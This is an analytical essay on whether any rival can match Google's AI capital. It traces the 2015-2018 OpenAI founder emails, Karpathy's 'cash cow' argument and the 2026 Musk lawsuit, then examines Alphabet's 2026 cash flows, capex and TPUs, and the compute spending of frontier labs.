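# Can anyone match Google in AI? The capital, talent and structure a counterweight needs

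## The 2018 argument that only Google had the money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as an attempt to keep Google from building advanced artificial intelligence first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if the work succeeded. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

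By January 2018 Musk had concluded that OpenAI was going to fail, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI scientist at Tesla, had told him it would fail because it could not raise the money. Their exchange raised the question of whether any organisation outside Google can gather enough capital, computing power and skilled people to match it in AI year after year, and people in the field still disagree about the answer.

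### Founding a rival to DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a win for the laboratory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and another founder, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk in September 2017 that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create "an AGI dictatorship". These fears explain why OpenAI's founders cared so much about who built AGI first, but they were a competitor's fears and are not evidence of what Hassabis intended.

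Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, he told the new staff that their competitors had them outmanned and outgunned "by a ridiculous margin". OpenAI later wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (5 March 2024) that it had received far less than $1 billion, with less than $45 million coming from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

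At first the founders could hope that good people would make up for this. Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of computers, though well worth having, mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in an update that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not make one big experiment run faster, so a university group could compete with Google. Then several research groups learned to join hundreds of chips together on a single experiment, which let them run one a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown ten to a hundred times.

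A month later Sutskever estimated the gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training, and he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had around 100,000. This was a guess about a rival, though he had worked at Google before joining OpenAI. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million in capital expenditure (capex, money spent on lasting assets such as data centres, servers and chips) and another $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the year. That was affordable, but his longer projection was harder to pay for. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, and he thought AGI might take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

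Nobody at OpenAI knew how to raise such a sum from donors. The founders spent the autumn of 2017 negotiating over a for-profit successor and fell out over who would control it. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it told Musk that November it would eventually need $10 billion, and that he called this totally impossible for a nonprofit. By the same account, in mid-January 2018 he congratulated the others on a successful round of fundraising and agreed that a sale of digital tokens could raise the $10 billion, but he had dropped the idea by the end of the month. OpenAI wrote this account during a lawsuit with Musk, so it is one party's version. An email in which Altman passed on staff worries about the token sale confirms that the plan was still under consideration on 21 January.

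### The exchange of 31 January 2018

On 31 January, Karpathy sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading meeting on deep learning. Google led with 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy cautioned that the measure was imperfect because companies differ in how much they care about publishing.

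Within the hour, Musk forwarded the count to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without immediate and dramatic action, he wrote, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He could think of two solutions, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and suggested perhaps doing both. To expand OpenAI, he wanted far larger donations and more credible board members. He then sent his message to Karpathy and asked what he thought made sense.

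Brockman answered first, late that evening, and disagreed. He argued that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI. He said it had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field over three years, and he wanted to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also disputed the use of paper submissions as evidence, because OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers. He reported that the people he and Sutskever had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. But in the same email he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. He mentioned that Altman was working on a new way of raising funds but did not describe it.

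Karpathy's long reply to Musk came about an hour after Brockman's. He was well placed to judge but not neutral. He had been a researcher at OpenAI until 2017, when he moved to Tesla, and he was now advising Musk, his employer, on whether OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out to the jury that Musk had helped to recruit Karpathy.

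### Karpathy's premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Work at the cutting edge of AI is expensive. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, not counting compute, and Karpathy thought they might since have grown to $500 million a year.
2. Compute is necessary for reaching AGI and may even be sufficient. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, in his view, while computing power, data and infrastructure had driven the progress.
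3. OpenAI's funding cannot reach the required scale. It was "burning cash", and its way of raising money could not support serious competition with a company worth $800 billion.
4. Open research helps Google for free. Google could copy a published advance almost at once and apply it at a scale that OpenAI could not afford.
5. Becoming a business would not solve the problem in time. A product built from scratch would take years and draw attention away from research, and investors might push the laboratory in the wrong directions.
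6. Other large companies would make poor partners. Karpathy named Apple and Amazon and expected an "incompatible company DNA" to sink any such attachment.
7. Only Tesla remains. OpenAI should attach itself to the carmaker and use it as a "cash cow".

Cutting-edge laboratories produce what are now usually called frontier models, AI models among the most capable in existence at a given time. Karpathy thought Google could go on paying for such work indefinitely, even if DeepMind never earned anything. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported a profit of roughly $20 billion for 2016. DeepMind's $250 million was a little over 1 per cent of that, and even $500 million would have been 2.5 per cent. Google also had Google Brain, its cloud business, its own AI chips and, by his estimate, about a third of all the research in the field.

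Karpathy compared the plan for Tesla to a two-stage rocket. The first stage, which Tesla had already built, was the supply chain for its Model 3 car, with a computer and a permanent internet connection in every vehicle. The second stage would be full self-driving, which depended on training large neural networks, and OpenAI's researchers could speed that up. If Tesla had a working system in two to three years, it would sell many vehicles, and the income would pay for AI research at the proper scale. Karpathy wrote that he could see nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

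Karpathy argued by elimination. He claimed that a laboratory without Google's money would fall behind, and that publishing its work would also help Google. He then ruled out ways of getting the money until one was left. He was less firm in ruling out a commercial company, conceding that OpenAI's team would probably attract a lot of investment and writing only that it was "unclear" whether such a company could catch up with Google. The argument also depends on his having considered every alternative, and he left out governments, although Brockman had written to Musk the previous July that OpenAI's path should end in a "government project" at some unspecified date.

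Musk forwarded the letter to Sutskever and Brockman in the early hours of 1 February and called it "exactly right". The afternoon before, he had named two ways forward, but now he wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of its "being a counterweight to Google" was small, though not zero. By OpenAI's account, he had been urging a merger with Tesla since the autumn, so Karpathy had given him a reasoned case for something he already wanted.

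Musk's conditions covered talent as well as money. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'* describes another reply of 1 February, in which Musk approved three of Brockman's candidates for the board and insisted that OpenAI hire significant numbers of key people away from Google and DeepMind, or else "assume failure".

OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk resigned from the board that month. At a farewell meeting on 20 February, he encouraged the team to pursue its own plan for raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only way to get that much money. On 26 December 2018, he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per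 year immediately or forget it."

Musk put OpenAI's chances at zero "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", a condition people often omit when they quote him. His forecast left open the possibility that OpenAI could succeed after such a change, which he said would require billions of dollars a year, starting immediately. He ended the email by hoping that he was wrong.

### How the emails became public

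These messages were private until Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. Within a week, OpenAI published some of the correspondence in a March post that quoted the "cash cow" and "counterweight" lines but left out Karpathy's name. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) was among the press reports that repeated them. Court exhibits later included the full letter and its author's name. OpenAI's December 2024 post added Brockman's reply, and more of the chain came out as the case went on.

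Both sides released what helped them, which affects how far the record can be trusted. The wording of the central emails is reliable, since OpenAI's quotations match the court exhibits. The claim that donations could never have paid for the work needs more caution, because it served the interests of everyone who made it. Musk wanted the laboratory inside Tesla, where Karpathy already worked. OpenAI had to justify becoming a business. It wrote in a March 2024 post that by 2017 its founders understood they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and its lawyers told the court in 2026 that the restructuring had been necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. The two sides' agreement therefore supports the claim less than agreement between opponents usually would, though Sutskever was making much the same point about hardware in his 2017 memos,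 before the quarrel began.

The trial did not settle who was right. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a jury of nine deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk had missed a three-year statute of limitations and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western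 United States. The judge thought he would struggle there because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders betrayed a charity, and the case did not test Karpathy's forecast. Testing it requires knowing what rivals have since raised and spent, and what would count as success.

### What would count as a counterweight

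Musk used the word "counterweight" without defining it. Here it means an organisation outside Google that is strong enough in AI that Google cannot set the technology's course alone. It does not have to beat Google, but it must be more than a good laboratory that Google can safely ignore, outbid or switch off. Three tests follow: independence, duration and size. They apply equally to OpenAI, to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and to xAI, the AI company Musk launched in 2023.

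Karpathy's letter doesn't say that a counterweight must be independent of Google, but the word implies it. Google could slow down a rival that relies on it for chips, data centres or funding, however large that rival may be. OpenAI was once in something like this position. In December 2018, three years after its founders set out to get ahead of Google, it was still running at least part of its work on Google's machines, and Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move the laboratory's computing "from Google to Microsoft".

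Karpathy used "sustainable" to refer to duration. Spending is sustained if an organisation can continue it year after year, either from its own income or from outside money that it can reliably renew. Operating cash flow and free cash flow help to judge this. Operating cash flow is the cash that a business generates before it pays for lasting assets, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. A firm that generates $100 billion and spends $60 billion on data centres has $40 billion of free cash flow. One that generates $10 billion and spends the same amount on data centres has to find $50 billion elsewhere, from savings, lenders or investors, and has to find it again the next year. Karpathy compared DeepMind's costs with Alphabet's profit, which is a looser guide because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its years of use, while the builder needs most of the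 cash at the start.

The remaining test is whether a rival has Google-scale capital, meaning yearly spending on AI computing power and research comparable to Google's. Karpathy did not specify whether he meant Google as it was when he wrote, with $20 billion in profit and a DeepMind that cost half a billion dollars a year to run, or Google as it would be when a rival caught up. The second target rises every time Google raises its budget, so a company could reach one and miss the other. Under either reading, his forecast covers the decade from 31 January 2018, so it expires on 31 January 2028, just under fourteen months from the beginning of December 2026.

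## How much capital Google has and where it comes from

Google's parent, Alphabet, reports Google's finances as part of its own. Alphabet's figures are close to Google's because its other ventures, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, brought in $0.8 billion of the group's $229.7 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026.

### From advertising to data centres

Most of Google's money comes from advertisers. In the six months to 30 June, adverts on Search, YouTube and partner websites brought in $158.9 billion, or 69 per cent of revenue, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Google Cloud, which rents computers and software to other organisations, brought in $44.8 billion. Subscriptions, app-store fees and devices added $25.3 billion.

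An advertiser on Search typically pays when somebody clicks. Google paid $31.4 billion of its advertising income in the half-year to the phone companies, browser makers and websites that sent it traffic. It also paid its staff, YouTube's content owners, its electricity suppliers and the tax authorities. After these payments, its operating cash flow was $84.9 billion. Over the same six months, Google spent $80.6 billion on capex, mainly servers, network equipment and data centres. Some of those machines run Search, YouTube and Google's Gemini models, and Cloud customers rent others, so part of the spending returns as revenue.

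Most of the money still comes from advertising. Google Services, the division that contains Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $80.1 billion in the half-year, compared with $15.4 billion for Cloud. Alphabet also had $11.2 billion in costs that it does not assign to any division and describes as mainly shared AI research. Search has long been the cash cow for Google's researchers, as Karpathy wanted Tesla to be for OpenAI.

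The table compares 2017, the last full year before Karpathy's letter, with 2018 and the two most recent years. The figures for 2017, 2018 and 2025 come from Alphabet's annual accounts. Those for 2026 combine the half-year filing with the third-quarter results reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

| $ billion | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Capex | Research and development | Free cash flow | Capex coverage |
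|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 110.9 | 37.1 | 13.2 | 16.6 | 23.9 | 2.8 |
| 2018 | 136.8 | 48.0 | 25.1 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 402.8 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 73.3 | 1.8 |
| 2026, January to September | 357.3 | 127.1 | 132.0 | 35.3 (January to June only) | −4.8 | 0.96 |

Capex coverage is operating cash flow divided by capex. When Google's coverage was 2.8, its operations produced almost three times what it spent on capex. A company with coverage below 1 has to pay for some of its capex from reserves or outside money. Google's capex in 2025 was about seven times that of 2017, but its operating cash flow had more than quadrupled, so it could still easily afford the spending. That changed in 2026, when Google spent 44 per cent more on capex in nine months than in all of 2025.

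Profit, the measure that Karpathy used, is now a poor guide to how much Google can spend. Alphabet reported $174.8 billion of net income for the first half of 2026, but $135.9 billion of its pre-tax profit was gains on shares in other companies, nearly all of which it had not sold. Most of the gain came from SpaceX and a private company that the filing does not name. Profit also leaves out most of the recent capex, which is deducted gradually as depreciation, and only once the equipment is ready to run. Alphabet's half-year depreciation was only $13.6 billion, against $80.6 billion of capex, and by June it had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service. Alphabet has already paid much of the cost of those assets, but it will reduce profits only later.

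### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's revenue for July to September was $127.6 billion, up 25 per cent on a year earlier. Cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and Search revenue grew 12 per cent to $63.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But operating cash flow fell 13 per cent to $42.3 billion while capex more than doubled to $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter, at minus $5.9 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

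Google's capex coverage for the quarter was about 0.82 (42.3 divided by 51.4), which means its operations paid for about 82 cents of each dollar of capital spending. The rest had to come from other sources.

Some of the shortfall was temporary. Google paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine in July and spent $3.2 billion adding to its inventory, which now consists largely of AI hardware awaiting delivery to customers. Without those two items, operating cash flow would have been about $50.7 billion and coverage 0.99. But this adjustment is generous to Google, because it intends to expand the business that holds the inventory, and capex is still rising.

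The slowdown in Search may matter more over a decade. Search grew 19 per cent in the first quarter, 17 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. On the October earnings call, Alphabet's managers gave several reasons, including exchange rates and weaker spending by some advertisers. They also acknowledged that people were making more use of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which currently earns less from its queries. The source is 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a summary and machine translation of the call on the Chinese portal NetEase. Total queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, so people have not abandoned Search. But Google's largest source of cash depends on earning as much from an AI answer as from a page of links, which Google has yet to show it can do.

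### Why Google raises outside money

In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. Together these raised more than four times the quarter's shortfall.

In the first quarter Alphabet sold notes in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs, including a sterling issue that falls due in 2126. Around the start of June, it announced a plan to sell shares. By 30 June, it had received $49.6 billion after costs: $20.5 billion from ordinary shares sold to the public, $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group, and $19 billion from preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones. It had also arranged to sell up to $40 billion more in shares in small amounts over time, mainly to cover taxes on its employees' share awards, but had not yet sold any. Gerut later wrote that Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion in June, which overstates what it had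 received. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described the plan as raising $80 billion for Google's AI buildout, but about half of that sum was not directly for AI, although using it for taxes does free other cash for data centres.

Across the second and third quarters, Google's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by $15 billion, and it raised about $111 billion from lenders and shareholders. The shortfall therefore explains only a small part of the fundraising. In the first half of the year, Google also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, chiefly the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. It was also preparing for larger bills, and its cash and marketable securities rose from $126.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $242.5 billion in June. The June total includes $80 billion of SpaceX shares that Alphabet could not yet freely sell.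 Even without them, the reserve was almost 18 times the third quarter's shortfall.

Google could also choose to close much of the gap. It spent $28.3 billion on share buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. It also has little debt for a business of its size. Long-term debt doubled to $98.2 billion in six months, but interest expense over that period was only $1.8 billion, compared with $80.5 billion of operating profit.

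Operations were still covering more than four-fifths of Alphabet's capex at the time of its October results. Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quoted, therefore went too far when he wrote after the results that the company was funding its AI building "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". He was right that its funding had changed. In 2018 Google could pay for everything it built, and for DeepMind, without asking anybody, but investors now have a say in how fast it expands. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 per cent in after-hours trading on the day of the results, which removed over $280 billion of market value, although weak growth in Search was part of the reason.

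An organisation can pass the test of duration set out earlier with outside money if it can reliably renew that money. Google passes because lenders and shareholders supplied far more than its shortfall, and it could shrink its plans to fit its income if they stopped. A rival whose customers pay for only a small part of its computing costs has no such fallback. If investors refused to fund it, it would have to cut the research itself.

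### The plans for 2026 and 2027, and a trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast in July (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), and in October it kept the range at $195 billion to $205 billion. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to reach that range, far more than in any previous quarter. If operations bring in about $52 billion in cash, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, that would cover 72% to 83% of the quarter's capex. For the full year, operating cash would cover around 90%.

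For 2027, Alphabet has promised only a significant increase. Gerut gave a figure of $300 billion but did not make clear whether it was the company's forecast or analysts'. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said more detail would come in the fourth quarter. Until then, the $300 billion is best read as an outside estimate.

Alphabet's contracts commit it to spending much further ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, put the total at $1.08 trillion, based on the third-quarter filing. The two largest items, which add up to $1.05 trillion, are $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centres and energy. Leases already running, on which Alphabet owed $24.3 billion in June, would account for the rest.

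Only part of this trillion dollars is Google AI spending. The purchase commitments include parts for chips that Google will sell to others, as well as video rights for YouTube. They also stretch over many years. Alphabet expects to fulfil most of its supply contracts by 2030, while some of its energy contracts run to 2054. Many of the energy contracts are take-or-pay, so Google owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the power. Of the $811.0 billion in purchase commitments in June, $200.7 billion was due within a year, which is a better guide to the annual burden.

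Alphabet's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Google has not yet earned, was $567.7 billion at the end of September, nearly all of it for Cloud. If those customers pay, much of the hardware already has a buyer, but Google will still owe its suppliers even if some customers cannot pay. Google has also provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, up from about $51 billion in June, under which it would have to pay certain bills for other companies' data centres and power equipment if those companies defaulted. It may never have to spend this money, but the guarantees make its exposure to an AI slump larger than its capex suggests.

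### What owning the TPU saves

Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and uses it alongside chips it buys from Nvidia. Designing its own chip mainly saves Google the profit it would pay a chip seller. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. A seller with a gross margin of 75 per cent, close to what Nvidia has reported in recent years, charges $40,000 for it. A company that designs its own chip pays closer to $10,000, plus its designers' wages.

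Google keeps only part of the $30,000, because the manufacturers, memory makers and its design partners also take a profit. Designing a chip costs about the same whether Google makes a thousand or a million, so the approach saves money only at a scale that few organisations reach. Chips are also only part of the total cost. Servers and network equipment make up about 60 per cent of the cost of Google's technical infrastructure, and land and buildings make up most of the rest. If chips were half the cost of a data centre and the TPU halved their price, the data centre would cost a quarter less. A rival buying Nvidia's chips would then have to spend a third more than Google for the same computing power, assuming the chips performed equally well. These proportions are only illustrative, because Alphabet does not disclose the saving or report TPUs separately from its other servers.

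Outside customers help pay for the design of Google's TPUs. Google has long rented out TPUs through its cloud, whose customers include Anthropic, a rival in which it owns a stake. In the second quarter of 2026 it began to record revenue from selling complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres, and it expects most of the revenue from the contracts signed so far to arrive in 2027. For now these sales use cash, because Google must buy the components before the customer pays. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that signed contracts covered all the TPU inventory, according to NetEase.

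Google designs the most developed alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it still has less computing power than it wants. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on the same call that Google had been short of computing power when developers began using Argon, a Gemini model launched two weeks earlier. Google rents capacity when it cannot build fast enough. In June it signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, and it planned to use more computing power from other companies in the fourth quarter, even though this would reduce Cloud's profit margin.

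### Comparing an owner with a renter

Google's capex overstates what it spends on its own AI, because the same data centres serve Cloud's customers. Alphabet does not divide its capex between the two. Cloud's share of revenue, 24 per cent in the third quarter, is a poor guide to the split, since a dollar of cloud revenue probably takes far more computing power to earn than a dollar of search advertising. The shared AI research costs, $11.2 billion for half a year, are too low because they leave out the cost of running AI inside Search and other products, and include only the depreciation on chips rather than their full purchase price. Google's yearly spending on its own AI must therefore lie between about $22 billion and the $200 billion or so of its entire capex. Whether a rival has "matched Google" can depend on which figure in that range is used.

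Alphabet spent $35.3 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, but this cannot simply be added to its capex. The figure covers all its products, not just AI, and includes depreciation on computers already counted in capex when Google bought them, so adding the two would count part of those computers' cost twice.

A rival that rents its computers can spend less at the start but more in total. If two laboratories need identical machines for five years, one might buy them for $50 billion upfront while the other rents them for $13 billion a year. The renter would pay $65 billion in all, because the rent includes a return for the machines' owner.

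| | Owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in the first year | $50 billion | nothing |
| Charge against profit each year | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Cash paid in the first year | $50 billion | $13 billion |
| Cash paid over five years | $50 billion | $65 billion |

The renter seems not to be competing at all if judged by capex, although it uses the same amount of computing power. Its rent counts as an operating cost and lowers its operating cash flow. The useful measure for such a company is cash burn, the cash it uses up in a period beyond what its business takes in. Capex coverage doesn't help, because a renter with almost no capex could have excellent coverage and still be running out of money.

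A fairer comparison of size would add a rival's yearly computing rent to any capex it has, and compare the total with Google's capex over several years rather than a single year of heavy building. If the rival rents from Google, the same machines appear in both Google's capex and the rival's costs. They should then be subtracted from Google's side, because the rival uses them.

### Google in 2018 and Google today

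The fixed yardstick for "Google-scale capital" is Google in 2018, when it spent $25.1 billion on capex and $21.4 billion on research and development. A rival that spent the combined $46.5 billion a year on AI computing and research would easily exceed what Google spent on them, since Google's total also paid for offices, phones, maps and much else, and counted some computers twice. That sum is well beyond what anyone was proposing for OpenAI at the time, and Musk's "billions per year" would have been a fraction of it.

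A rival has to be compared with Google as it is today, and Google's spending is still rising. Its planned capex for 2026 is about eight times the 2018 figure, and it spends roughly $70 billion a year on research and development. A laboratory that works only on AI does not need to match all of that, for the reasons above, but nobody outside Alphabet knows how much to subtract. Google's capex will more than double between 2025 and 2026 if it keeps to its plan, so a rival that doubled its own spending this year would still fall further behind.

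## What a rival must spend on computing power, and what it buys

The gap between Google's spending and a rival's matters only if computing power determines who builds the best AI. Karpathy thought it largely did, and called compute necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. Ilya Sutskever had given Musk and Brockman a fuller argument for this view six months earlier, in a memo of 12 July 2017.

Sutskever had noticed that AI breakthroughs consistently came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He attributed this to human psychology. Researchers who wait longer cannot keep the whole experiment in their heads and improve it step by step, and those who get a result sooner try a bigger model. What a laboratory can discover therefore depends on how large an experiment it can finish in about a week. With ten times as many chips, properly connected, it can do roughly ten times as much computation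 in that time.

He estimated that Google Brain had 100,000 GPUs, which by this reasoning gave Google an advantage in finding ideas as well as applying them. He thought Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program.

Sutskever did not think chips alone would be enough, because he wrote that the field still lacked several key ideas, such as how a system could apply what it had learned about one thing to another. But he expected researchers with enough hardware to find them, just as physicists would work out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator. He was too confident about the pace, predicting that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. His main claim has held up better, and the way laboratories now divide their computing budgets helps explain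 why.

### What a laboratory uses compute for

A final training run produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. The company then runs the finished model for its customers, which engineers call inference.

Final training runs take a small part of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that they took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimated shares were 22.6 per cent of $141 million and 12.3 per cent of $216 million respectively.

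The Chinese totals come from documents that both companies published before listing in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations in each run by the number that a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3.00. The results have wide margins of error, partly because chips in real use reach only a fraction of their advertised speed. But no plausible correction would make final runs the main expense at OpenAI. Most of its R&D compute went to finding out what worked, which is where Sutskever expected a large cluster to help.

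Inference takes the rest of a laboratory's compute. The table's OpenAI figures come from press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and from the even split for 2025 in the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 figures are also Epoch AI estimates based on press reports. Its 2026 figures come from its share prospectus, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

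| Laboratory and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third |

A rival's customers can pay for much of its research. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If less than a third of that compute spending went on serving customers, as in the half-year as a whole, then serving them cost less than $1.9 billion, and the other $3.7 billion or more went mainly on building the next models. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to spend that money again every quarter.

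### How training costs have grown

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. Their figures include the value that chips lose during the run, along with servers, networking and electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better ones appear, so one worth $30,000 at the start of a 90-day run would add about $2,400 to the cost. When they used cloud rental prices instead, the costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate.

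By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. A newcomer that can rent its machines, or use them for other work afterwards, faces a much lower barrier than one that must buy a cluster for a single model. A rival must also pay its staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of it, including their equity.

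Spending appears to have grown faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. The compute in frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to Epoch's figure. Better chips therefore supply some of the extra compute, and the laboratories pay for the rest.

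The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly than either trend. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, used Epoch's database to July 2026 and found that the cost of the most expensive run had grown about tenfold since GPT-4, or doubled each year. That implies a record of about $400 million, whereas Cottier and colleagues had projected $1 billion by the start of 2027. The database may lack the most expensive runs because companies now disclose little about training.

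OpenAI also changed how it used its compute. GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI put the company's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Looking only at the final run would therefore have given the false impression that competing was getting cheaper.

### Who owns the world's compute and who uses it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s, because each TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

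By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Google owned around a quarter of this capacity and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of Google's share was its own TPUs. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

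OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and Google's AI researchers use only part of what Google owns. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of chip use in December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Laboratory | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
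| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

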